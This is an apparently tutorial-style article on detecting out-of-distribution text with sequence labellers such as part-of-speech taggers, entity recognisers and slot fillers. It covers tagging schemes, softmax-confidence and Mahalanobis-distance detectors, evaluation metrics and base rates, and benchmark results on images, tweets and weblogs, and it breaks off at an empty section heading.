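# Out-of-distribution detection for sequence labelling in natural language processing

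## What sequence labelling is and how detection of unfamiliar text is tested

Sequence labelling is a family of natural language processing tasks in which a model gives one label to every token of a sentence. A token is usually a word or a punctuation mark. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise, while a trained model is in use, input that comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. For example, when a tagger trained on newspaper articles is run on tweets, it still outputs a label for every word, often with high probability. The labels alone don't show that the text is unfamiliar, so an OOD detector should flag it.

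Researchers designed most such detectors for image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture. A tagger labels every word, and each label depends partly on the surrounding words. It is therefore unclear how well the image methods work for taggers, especially those that measure how far an input is from the training classes in the network's internal representations.

### Three tasks and one tagging scheme

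*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook, covers two of the main sequence labelling tasks. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word its grammatical category. Named-entity recognition finds names and sorts them into types such as person or location. The other relevant task, slot filling, comes from voice assistants and other dialogue systems, where the model picks out the parts of a request that the system needs in order to act.

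One sentence can carry all three kinds of label. Liu and Lane (2016), in *Joint Online Spoken Language Understanding and Language Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, show a request from ATIS, a collection of recorded flight enquiries, with its slot labels. The other two rows below add part-of-speech tags in the style of the Penn Treebank (a large hand-tagged corpus) and entity tags for persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names.

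| Token | show | flights | from | Seattle | to | San | Diego | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | verb | plural noun | preposition | proper noun | preposition | proper noun | proper noun | noun |
| Named entity | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | O |
| Slot | O | O | O | B-fromloc | O | B-toloc | I-toloc | B-depart_date |

Seattle and San Diego have the same entity type but fill different slots. Qiu, Ding and He (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Pre-trained Language Model Embedding for Slot Filling Task*, make the same point with "Boston", which an entity recogniser labels as a city and a slot filler labels as a departure point. The set of classes depends on the task, so which classes count as unfamiliar does too.

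The prefixes belong to the BIO scheme, in which B marks the beginning of an entity or slot, I marks a token inside it, and O marks a token outside all of them. The tags go back to Ramshaw and Marcus's *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, which used them to find noun phrases with a program that changed one word's tag at a time. If phrases were marked with brackets instead, a local change could leave a bracket unmatched. Tags avoid this because a simple rule turns any sequence of them into valid phrases.

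They used B only for the first word of a phrase that directly follows another phrase. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* gives the example "The postman gave the man a letter", in which only "a" receives a B. Without it, "the man a letter" would be read as one phrase. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, keep that convention for the newswire benchmark that most later work on named entities uses. A year earlier, Tjong Kim Sang's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* had put a B on the first word of every entity, as in the table above. The choice of convention matters for a detector that works with class centres because it determines how many classes there are and how many training tokens each one holds.

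The O tag covers verbs, prepositions, punctuation and every kind of name that the annotators had no category for, and it is by far the largest class. *E-NER* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 16.8% of the words in the CoNLL-2003 data belong to entities, so about five in six are tagged O.

### A score, a threshold, and what they are for

An OOD detector uses a scoring function to turn an input into a single number and a threshold to turn that number into a decision. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, still define the problem as mapping high-dimensional data to a scalar OOD score. Here, a higher score means that the input looks more foreign, though some papers use the opposite convention.

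The threshold can be set without foreign data. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, compare each new score with the scores of a held-out part of the familiar data. Flagging everything above the 95th percentile, for instance, produces false alarms on roughly 5% of familiar inputs. Finding out how many foreign inputs the threshold catches requires testing it on such inputs.

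Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a different problem from detecting the model's own mistakes, although the same score often serves for both. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats the two separately. A tagger trained on newswire may correctly label "the" in a tweet as a determiner, even though the token is OOD. It may also mislabel an ambiguous word in an ordinary news article, where the text is in-distribution.

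In practice, detecting a model's errors can be very different from detecting OOD text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative movie reviews. It was right on 93.8% of held-out movie reviews and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. A perfect error detector would therefore have been useless for detecting OOD text, because it would have flagged the Yelp reviews slightly less often than the movie reviews.

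### What can change in the text

Under domain shift, the labels stay the same while the style, topic or source of the text changes. The usual example is moving from newswire to tweets, which both contain nouns and verbs but differ in spelling and sentence structure. Arora and colleagues call this background shift.

Label-set shift introduces categories that the model never learned. *Novel Slot Detection* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example request "play is this my world by leo arnaud", where "is this my world" is an album title. A system with no album slot may mistake the title for a playlist and take the wrong action. Ideally, it would mark the title as an unknown slot, so that it could give a safe fallback reply and its developers could see which feature users want.

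Papers disagree about whether both of these count as OOD. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes both but formally defines OOD detection by label-set shift alone. In that definition, the training data have classes 1 to K, the test data may also contain a class K+1 for everything new, and the system must classify the known classes correctly and assign the rest to K+1. A tweet whose words all take familiar part-of-speech tags contains nothing from class K+1, so one of the most common tests for taggers does not test OOD detection under this definition.

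A word that is absent from the training data can still belong to a known slot. If the training requests of a flight-booking system never mention Tulsa and a user asks for "flights from Tulsa", the system should still fill the existing slot with "Tulsa". Wu and colleagues treat this problem, called out-of-vocabulary (OOV) recognition, separately from the detection of unknown slots. New words appear even in ordinary test sets. They make up 5.95% of the words in the test portion of Snips, a set of voice-assistant requests, and 0.77% in that of ATIS.

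Out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words and out-of-distribution text overlap in real data. Zhang and colleagues report an OOV rate of 62% for the entities in a Twitter test set, and of 71% in a version of the CoNLL-2003 newswire with typing errors added. A detector that flagged only rare strings could therefore do quite well on tweets, but it would also wrongly flag a rare name such as "Tulsa" in otherwise familiar text.

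### Tokens, entities and sentences

A photograph from another collection is OOD as a whole, but it is much less clear what it means for a single token to be OOD. In the tests on tweets, every token of every tweet counts as OOD and every token of the newswire test set counts as in-distribution. The word "the" in a tweet therefore counts as OOD only because of its source, even if its meaning and correct tag are the same as in newswire.

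Hendrycks and Gimpel answer that the detector is judging each word in its context. This is partly right, because a tagger's internal representation of "the" depends on the neighbouring words and may well look unusual between a hashtag and a misspelling. But people also tweet ordinary sentences, such as "the game starts at noon", and the test still counts a low OOD score on each of those words as a miss. The best attainable result is therefore presumably below 100%, though nobody knows by how much.

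In tests of label-set shift, annotation rather than source determines which words count as novel. The album request comes from a single user, but only the four words of its title count as novel; "play" and "by" remain O, and "leo arnaud" remains an artist. The title words "is", "this", "my" and "world" are very common in English, and only their role in this request is new.

A detector can also score larger units. At the entity level, it scores an extracted name or phrase as a whole. A span-based recogniser can do this by classifying every run of words up to a maximum length, which gives each entity one score directly. At the sentence level, the detector gives the complete text one score. Sjögren and Trygg build a sentence's representation by taking the largest value in each dimension across its tokens' representations. Averaging is a common alternative.

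Testing detection on whole sentences works fairly well for tweets. It mostly avoids the question of whether a common word like "the" is out-of-distribution, because the tweet as a whole does come from another source. It works less well for unknown slots, because the developer wants to know which words the system failed to cover, and a sentence-level result would not show that.

### Features, softmax confidence and dropout

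The internal representation of a token is a vector, its features or embedding, which a hidden layer of the network computes from the token and its context. In the part-of-speech tagger of Sjögren and Trygg it has 128 numbers. The last layer converts the features into one raw score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ labels, and the softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities. Softmax confidence is the largest of them:

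$$c = \max_{k} \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A low $c$ suggests OOD input, so $1-c$ can serve as the OOD score. The method needs no extra training or access to the hidden layers, so nearly every paper includes it as a baseline.

The softmax formula can turn small differences in raw scores into high confidence because it uses an exponential. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%, and raising the top score from 4 to 6 lifts it to 99%. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known labels, which leaves no room for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They accept that confidence is a poor measure of how likely the model is to be right, and argue only that it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which is the ordering a detector needs.

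Monte Carlo dropout instead uses disagreement between repeated runs of the same network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, which reasons with many plausible models at once. For detection, one leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network repeatedly, which gives slightly different probabilities each time. The OOD score is the entropy of these predictions, commonly computed from their average $\bar p_k$ as $-\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$. It is low when the runs all give the same label a high probability, and high when they favour different labels or spread probability across several. Sjögren and Trygg use 30 runs, so each sentence takes thirty times the computation. The network must also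 have been trained with dropout.

### How the tests count success

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 5% of the tokens are out-of-distribution, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Most papers therefore report measures that summarize performance across all thresholds.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD items caught against the share of in-distribution items wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen in-distribution item. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the ratio of OOD to in-distribution items in the test.

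That makes AUROC easy to compare between tests, but it can overstate how well a detector works when foreign items are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are foreign, a threshold might catch half of them while flagging 5% of the familiar tokens. Those rates would look respectable on the curve, but 495 of the detector's 545 alarms would be false.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects this. Precision is the share of flagged items that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD items that the detector flags. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector with no skill scores the base rate, the share of OOD items in the test. AUPR also depends on which class the detector is meant to find. On the same tweets with the same scores, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUPR of 98% for finding newswire tokens, where guessing gives 92%, and 41% for finding tweet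 tokens, where guessing gives 7.7%. From here on, AUPR refers to finding the OOD items.

The two areas can rank detectors differently. They agree if one detector's curve lies above the other's throughout. *Resolving power (2023)* explains that when the curves cross, AUPR favours the detector that does better among its highest-scoring items, where false alarms are still few. It also warns that an AUPR estimated from a small, imbalanced sample is imprecise.

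Some papers also report a false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, but they define it in two different ways. In the survey by Lang and colleagues, it is the share of foreign items wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Arora and colleagues report the share of familiar items wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the foreign ones. Lower is better in both cases, but the two numbers can't be compared directly.

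Work on unknown slots mostly uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one chosen threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Token F1 scores each word separately, while span F1 gives credit only for matching a complete entity or slot exactly. Suppose a detector marks only "this my world" in the album title "is this my world". At the token level, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%, for an F1 of 86%. At the span level, its F1 is zero because the only span it found is not an exact match. Ordinary entity recognition has a related difficulty, since training scores each token separately but the final evaluation scores whole spans. *From BERT to T5 (2026)* attributes part of its models' errors to that mismatch.

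### Why an AUPR needs its base rate

Sjögren and Trygg applied softmax confidence to tweets and reached an AUPR of 66%. They call this better than Hendrycks and Gimpel's 41% and suggest that more varied training data may explain the gain. Their comparison leaves out the base rates. The base rate for the 41% was 7.7%. Suppose that 60% of the tokens used to compute the 66% came from tweets.

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 tokens, each detector uses a threshold at which it catches half of the OOD tokens. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that its precision at that threshold equals its AUPR.

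| | AUPR 41%, base rate 7.7% | AUPR 66%, base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| OOD tokens in the test | 770 | 6,000 |
| Familiar tokens in the test | 9,230 | 4,000 |
| OOD tokens caught | 385 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 554 | 1,545 |
| Share of familiar tokens wrongly flagged | 6% | 39% |

When both detectors catch the same share of unfamiliar tokens, the one with the higher AUPR raises more than six times as many false alarms per familiar token. Its AUPR of 66% is only a little above the 60% expected from random guessing, whereas the other detector's 41% is more than five times the 7.7% expected from guessing.

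*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves (2020)* gives the general reason. Recall does not depend on the mixture of classes, but precision at a fixed recall does, because a larger supply of familiar items means more false alarms. One can therefore recompute precision for a different mixture, and *Master your Metrics with Calibration (2019)* proposes doing so routinely, with a common reference base rate for all datasets. If $\pi$ is the actual base rate and $\pi_0$ the reference, the number of false alarms gets multiplied by

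$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

before one calculates precision. Moving the 41% detector to a base rate of 60% makes this factor about 0.056. Its 554 false alarms shrink to 31 against 385 correct ones, and precision rises to 93%. In the other direction, the 66% detector falls to about 10% at a base rate of 7.7%.

These conversions hold for a single threshold. AUPR averages over all thresholds, so the exact converted figure depends on the shape of the curve, but the ranking does not. As long as precision never drops below the base rate, a detector with an AUPR of 41% at a base rate of 7.7% must score between 74% and 93% at a base rate of 60%, which is still above 66%. F1 also changes with the base rate because it is calculated from precision and recall.

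## The class-conditional distance detector and its results on images

Softmax confidence uses only the class probabilities that a network outputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Its detector works with an existing classifier without changing the classifier's weights. It combines the distance to the nearest class with a small change to the input and a weighted combination of the network's layers. Later researchers mostly kept only the distance, although much of the detector's original success came from the input change and layer combination.

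### Class centres and a shared covariance matrix

Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of training image $i$ and $y_i$ its class. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ images, the detector stores the mean feature vector $\mu_c$. It also stores one covariance matrix, computed from all $N$ images, which records how much the features vary around their own class centre and which of them vary together:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

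Sharing one covariance matrix across classes allows it to be estimated from all the training images, which helps because the distance requires the matrix's inverse. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, and Lee and colleagues' network gives each image 512 features. A covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse because there are fewer images than features.

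The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new feature vector $z$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

and the OOD score is the smallest of these values over all classes. The inverse matrix makes the typical spread within a class the unit of measurement. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within classes and another has a standard deviation of 1. A deviation of 5 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance along the variable feature, but it adds 25 along the stable one. Taking the square root at the end leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

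Lee and colleagues derive the formula from a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and the shared covariance. Up to a constant, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is then $-\tfrac12 d_c^2(z)$, which expands to

$$-\tfrac12\, z^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c$$

The quadratic term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so converting the densities to class probabilities cancels it. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, the same form as a softmax layer. The distance keeps the quadratic term, so it can still grow when $z$ moves away from every class at once.

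Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but a good softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" have that distribution. As evidence, they assigned test images to the nearest class centre and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. That suggests the centres are in sensible places, but it is much weaker evidence that the features spread around them in the way the model assumes.

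### Changing the input and combining layers

The change to the input starts from the nearest class $\hat c$. The detector calculates the gradient of the distance to that class with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that shortens the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}^2(f(x))\right)$$

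Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. The detector then measures the distance again, using $\hat x$. Adversarial attacks use a similar gradient step to make a classifier fail, but this one makes each image look more typical of a known class. The step helps only if it reduces the distance more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones, which Lee and colleagues show by experiment but do not prove.

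The detector repeats this procedure at several layers of the network, with separate centres and a separate covariance matrix at each. An intermediate layer of an image network produces a grid of values for every channel, so the detector first averages each grid to a single number. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores. The weights come from logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, trained to separate familiar images from foreign ones.

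That step needs examples of foreign images. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 foreign images, both for this step and to choose $\varepsilon$. The foreign images came from the same collection that they then tested on. The detector therefore had information about the kind of novelty it would be tested on, which a deployed system usually wouldn't have.

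### The results of 2018

One experiment adds the detector's parts one at a time. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the foreign images were house numbers from SVHN. The comparison includes ODIN, the strongest earlier detector, which rescales the softmax scores and slightly changes the input. The middle column gives the share of foreign images detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

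| Detector | Foreign images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Distance, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Distance with input change | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance clearly beat softmax confidence but did much worse than ODIN. With either addition, it did better than ODIN. The full detector beat ODIN on all the pairs of image sets in the study, sometimes by a wide margin. With a CIFAR-100 network and photographs of scenes as the foreign set, it caught 90.9% of the foreign images, while ODIN caught 45.6%.

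Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the detector on adversarial images, which are familiar pictures altered slightly to mislead the classifier, instead of real foreign images. For the same CIFAR-100 network, the share of scenes caught fell from 90.9% to 56.6%, and the share of house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. They remark that the detector tuned this way still outperforms ODIN tuned on real foreign images, which is true of most pairs. However, ODIN does better in three of the four tests of a CIFAR network on house numbers. The detector's best results therefore depended heavily on tuning with images from the foreign set.

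### Total, within-class and between-class covariance

A simpler detector ignores the labels and fits one Gaussian to all the training features. It needs the overall mean $\mu$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_T$, and its squared distance is

$$d_0^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma_T^{-1}\,(z-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_T=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

To compare it with the class-conditional version, split each deviation from the overall mean into a deviation from the class centre and the deviation of that centre from the overall mean:

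$$z_i-\mu = (z_i-\mu_{y_i}) + (\mu_{y_i}-\mu)$$

Substituting this into $\Sigma_T$ and multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them are cross terms, and both vanish. Within a class, $\mu_c-\mu$ is constant and the deviations $z_i-\mu_c$ add up to zero, so their products also add up to zero. What remains is

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B, \qquad \Sigma_B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top$$

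The total covariance is therefore the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ plus the covariance between the class centres $\Sigma_B$. Training a classifier pushes the centres apart, which increases $\Sigma_B$ relative to $\Sigma_W$. The single-Gaussian distance divides by the total covariance, so it gives less weight to differences in the directions that separate the classes. It also measures from the overall mean, where there may be no training data.

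The between-class part spans at most $K-1$ dimensions, because the centres of the $K$ classes are measured from their overall mean. For a newswire tagger with nine tags (two for each of four entity types, plus O), the limit is eight.

One example has two features and two Gaussian classes of equal size, centred at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Both centres lie 4 units horizontally from the overall mean of $(0,0)$, so the between-class variance is 16 horizontally and 0 vertically. The total variance is then 17 horizontally and 1 vertically. The table gives the distances after taking the square root, and the confidence of the softmax classifier that follows from these two Gaussians.

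| Point | Class-conditional distance | Single-Gaussian distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class centre | 0 | 0.97 | over 99.9% |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| (8, 0), beyond one class | 4 | 1.9 | over 99.9% |
| (4, 4), above one class | 4 | 4.1 | over 99.9% |

The three points other than the class centre are equally atypical under the class-conditional distance, since each lies four standard deviations from the nearest centre. The single-Gaussian distance is smallest at the empty midpoint between the classes, which makes that point more typical than a class centre. It does detect the point at $(4,4)$, because the classes don't differ vertically and the two covariances agree in that direction. Softmax confidence detects only the midpoint.

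The single-Gaussian version can completely miss out-of-distribution inputs that fall between the classes. But it needs no labels, and it can work as well as the class-conditional version when inputs differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the classes.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, put the two distances together. Their relative distance subtracts the single-Gaussian squared distance from the class-conditional one:

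$$\text{score}(z) = \min_c\, d_c^2(z) - d_0^2(z)$$

They designed it for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes in content and style. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 may receive images from CIFAR-10, and both sets contain small photographs of everyday things. On this pair, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 74.9%, against 80.1% for softmax confidence.

To find out why, they split the squared distance into a sum over independent directions, $\sum_j l_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $l_j$ is the deviation along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the within-class variance in that direction. Foreign images had clearly larger terms than familiar ones in the 120 directions of greatest variance, but the two groups looked alike in the remaining directions. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ scales the terms so that a familiar image contributes about 1 in each direction on average. The many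 uninformative terms therefore add random variation to the sum, which obscures the differences in the informative ones.

Subtracting $d_0^2$ removes most of that variation. Where the class centres coincide, the within-class and total covariances are equal and the two terms cancel. The AUROC rose to 81.0%, slightly above that of softmax confidence. On DNA sequences, it rose from 53.1% to 69.0%.

The worked example also shows a weakness of relative distance. With those two classes, the relative score of a point $(x,y)$ is $(|x|-4)^2 - x^2/17$, which does not depend on $y$. The midpoint $(0,0)$ scores 16, well above the $-0.9$ of a class centre, but $(4,4)$ and even $(4,400)$ also score $-0.9$. Relative distance relies on novelty showing up in the features that distinguish the known classes. Ren and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated data in which the foreign points differ in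 such a feature, and relative distance separates them perfectly. It would have done much worse if the foreign points had differed in the other features instead.

Relative distance also helps less after fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on the task at hand. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on requests to a dialogue system, some of which had a purpose outside the known list. With the pretrained features, relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 97.9% and relative distance 97.6%. They conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few uninformative features to cancel. On the DNA data, however, the plain distance reached only 55.9% even after fine-tuning, against 72.0% for relative distance.

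Longer training can make the plain distance a worse detector. In a smaller network for the DNA task, its AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the network's accuracy on familiar test sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the main tests used classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes, and the plain distance's performance varied widely between them. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two pretrained networks, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a SwinV2, on foreign images from NINCO, a hand-checked set. SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of the foreign images with SwinV2, compared with 31.3% with the ViT.

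Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features in a class were Gaussian, nearly all their vectors would have about the same length in a thousand dimensions. In SwinV2, the lengths vary strongly within and between classes. Short vectors got low OOD scores whether or not the image was familiar. A plain black image tends to produce weak activations and hence a short vector, so it could be scored as familiar.

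To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length, $z/\lVert z\rVert$, before estimating the centres and the covariance, and do the same with each test image. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five foreign sets, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. With relative distance, the share fell less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The change worsened results for three models, including two ViTs whose vector lengths already roughly matched what a Gaussian model predicts.

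The size of the gain depends heavily on the networks tested. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report that normalisation lowered the average over twelve ImageNet transformers only from 37.2% to 36.0%. Dividing by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$ instead, with the exponent $\beta$ chosen for each network from familiar data alone, lowered it to 35.3%.

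Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a term for the variance of the distances across classes. A familiar image tends to lie close to one centre and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. A foreign image more often lies at a similar distance from many centres. Their comparison follows a common benchmark protocol, OpenOOD, and gives these AUROCs, averaged over foreign sets and, for ImageNet, over three networks:

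| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Class-conditional distance | 88.1% | 66.9% | 80.2% |
| The same on normalised features | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Normalised, with variance term | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

Without normalisation, the distance does worse than softmax confidence on all three, by almost 12 points on CIFAR-100. These results look very different from those of 2018, but the networks and foreign sets also differ, and the detector now lacks the two additions and is no longer tuned on the foreign set used to test it. With normalisation, it is among the best detectors. The variance term adds about another point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its weight must be tuned on validation data that include foreign images.

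The normalised distance still performs poorly on harder foreign sets. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes and ended up there through labelling errors. They ran 21 detectors on a strong classifier. The normalised distance was the best of them on both NINCO, where it let through 16.9% of the foreign images, and the new set, where it let through 65.0%.

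Some of these failures may occur with any distance measure, because if a network gives a new class the same features as a known one, there is no distance between them to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes such an overlap, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best detector depends on the network and the severity of the shift. On fine-tuned ViTs, the best scores were mainly those that measure how badly a low-dimensional reconstruction fits the features. They took the success of normalisation as a sign that the idea behind the Mahalanobis distance was sound but the raw features were unsuitable.

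Müller and Hein note that researchers now use only the features just before the output, rather than combining layers. *TrustMix* (2026) is one exception. It averages the distance over several layers, including those after each transformer block, and reports a better OOD signal in deeper networks. A plain average has no weights to fit, so it needs no OOD examples.

### What changes when the items are tokens

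The distance formulas apply to any set of labelled vectors, and normalisation needs no change for a tagger. Sjögren and Trygg tried the class-conditional distance on a part-of-speech tagger, and it failed. Applying it to tokens requires several choices that don't arise with an image classifier.

One choice is which vectors to use. A tagger already has a vector for each token at every layer, so there is no need to average over a grid as there is with images. But many pretrained language models split rare words into pieces, so "Tulsa" may have two or three vectors. One can use the first or average them. The choice of layer probably matters more than it does for images. Close to the input, a token's vector reflects mainly the word itself, which may help with the odd spellings in tweets but would be of little use for the album title "is this my world", whose words are all common.

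It is also less obvious what a class is. The natural choice is to treat each tag as a class, which separates B-LOC from I-LOC. Under the CoNLL-2003 convention, however, some B classes have very few tokens, so their centres are poorly estimated. Merging the two tags gives a more reliable centre for locations but mixes first words with later ones. A developer who discovers a missing slot could at least add it without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues add new image classes this way, by calculating one more mean and updating the shared covariance.

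The O tag causes the most trouble. The shared covariance is an average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, so in the CoNLL-2003 data O accounts for about five-sixths of the weight in the matrix used to score persons and locations. O also covers different kinds of tokens. If both clusters in the worked example carried the O tag, one made up of verbs and the other of punctuation, the class-conditional distance would become the single-Gaussian distance, and the empty point $(0,0)$ would again get a score of 0.

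One could split O into smaller classes, for instance by part of speech or by clustering, but the result would then depend on the split. Without a centre for O, ordinary verbs and prepositions would look out-of-distribution, unless the detector scored only the tokens that the tagger labels as entities. The detector would then miss any new kind of entity that the tagger labels O.

The change to the input needs a substitute for text, because a word can't be altered slightly the way a pixel can. The obvious solution is to shift the vector that the network looks up for each word before its first layer. The network can process the shifted vector even though it matches no word in the vocabulary. The step size $\varepsilon$ must be tuned again, since word vectors and pixels have different scales. The adversarial examples that Lee and colleagues used for tuning need a similar workaround.

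A token's features also depend on its neighbours. Shifting a whole sentence to bring one token closer to its class changes the features of all the others, so each token needs its own gradient and its own second run through the network. A 20-token sentence therefore needs 20 of each. Following the gradient of the tokens' summed distances would require only one of each, but the shift would then reduce the total distance, and a single foreign word might hardly affect the direction of the shift.

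## A newswire tagger tested on tweets and weblogs with softmax confidence

Softmax confidence avoids most of these choices. A tagger already outputs a probability for every tag at every word, so the detector only needs the largest one. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on a part-of-speech tagger in 2016, in what seems to be the earliest test of OOD detection on a sequence labeller. The method worked moderately well on tweets and poorly on weblogs.

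### The tagger and its results

The tagger was trained on 90% of the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which uses 45 part-of-speech tags. It was a bidirectional LSTM with three layers of 128 neurons. This type of recurrent network reads each sentence in both directions, so a word's features depend on the words before and after it. The word vectors started from random values, so all the tagger's information about words came from the newspaper text.

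The out-of-distribution words came from tweets and the weblogs in the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of web text. The table compares the results with some of the study's tests on images and whole documents. The last column gives the average softmax confidence on the out-of-distribution items.

| Familiar data | Foreign data | AUROC | AUPR | Base rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
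| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95% | 97% | 67% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN scenes | 91% | 96% | 73% | 56% |
| Movie reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 60% | 11% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 45% | 16% | 65% |
| Newswire words | Tweet words | 80% | 41% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Newswire words | Weblog words | 61% | 30% | 14% | 93% |

A random word from a tweet had lower confidence than a random newswire word 80% of the time. For weblog words the figure was 61%, not far above chance. The method separated product reviews from movie reviews as well as it separated scenes from CIFAR-10 photographs, so text itself doesn't seem to be what makes detection difficult.

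The AUPRs exaggerate the gap between images and tweets. At the tweets' base rate of 7.7%, the 97% for scenes would fall to between 57% and 92%, depending on the shape of the curve. That is still better than the 41% for tweets, which Sjögren and Trygg later compared with their own 66%. The same conversion widens the gap between tweets and weblogs. At the weblogs' base rate of 14%, the tweet result would rise to between 45% and 58%, compared with the detector's 30% on weblogs.

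### Why weblogs are harder

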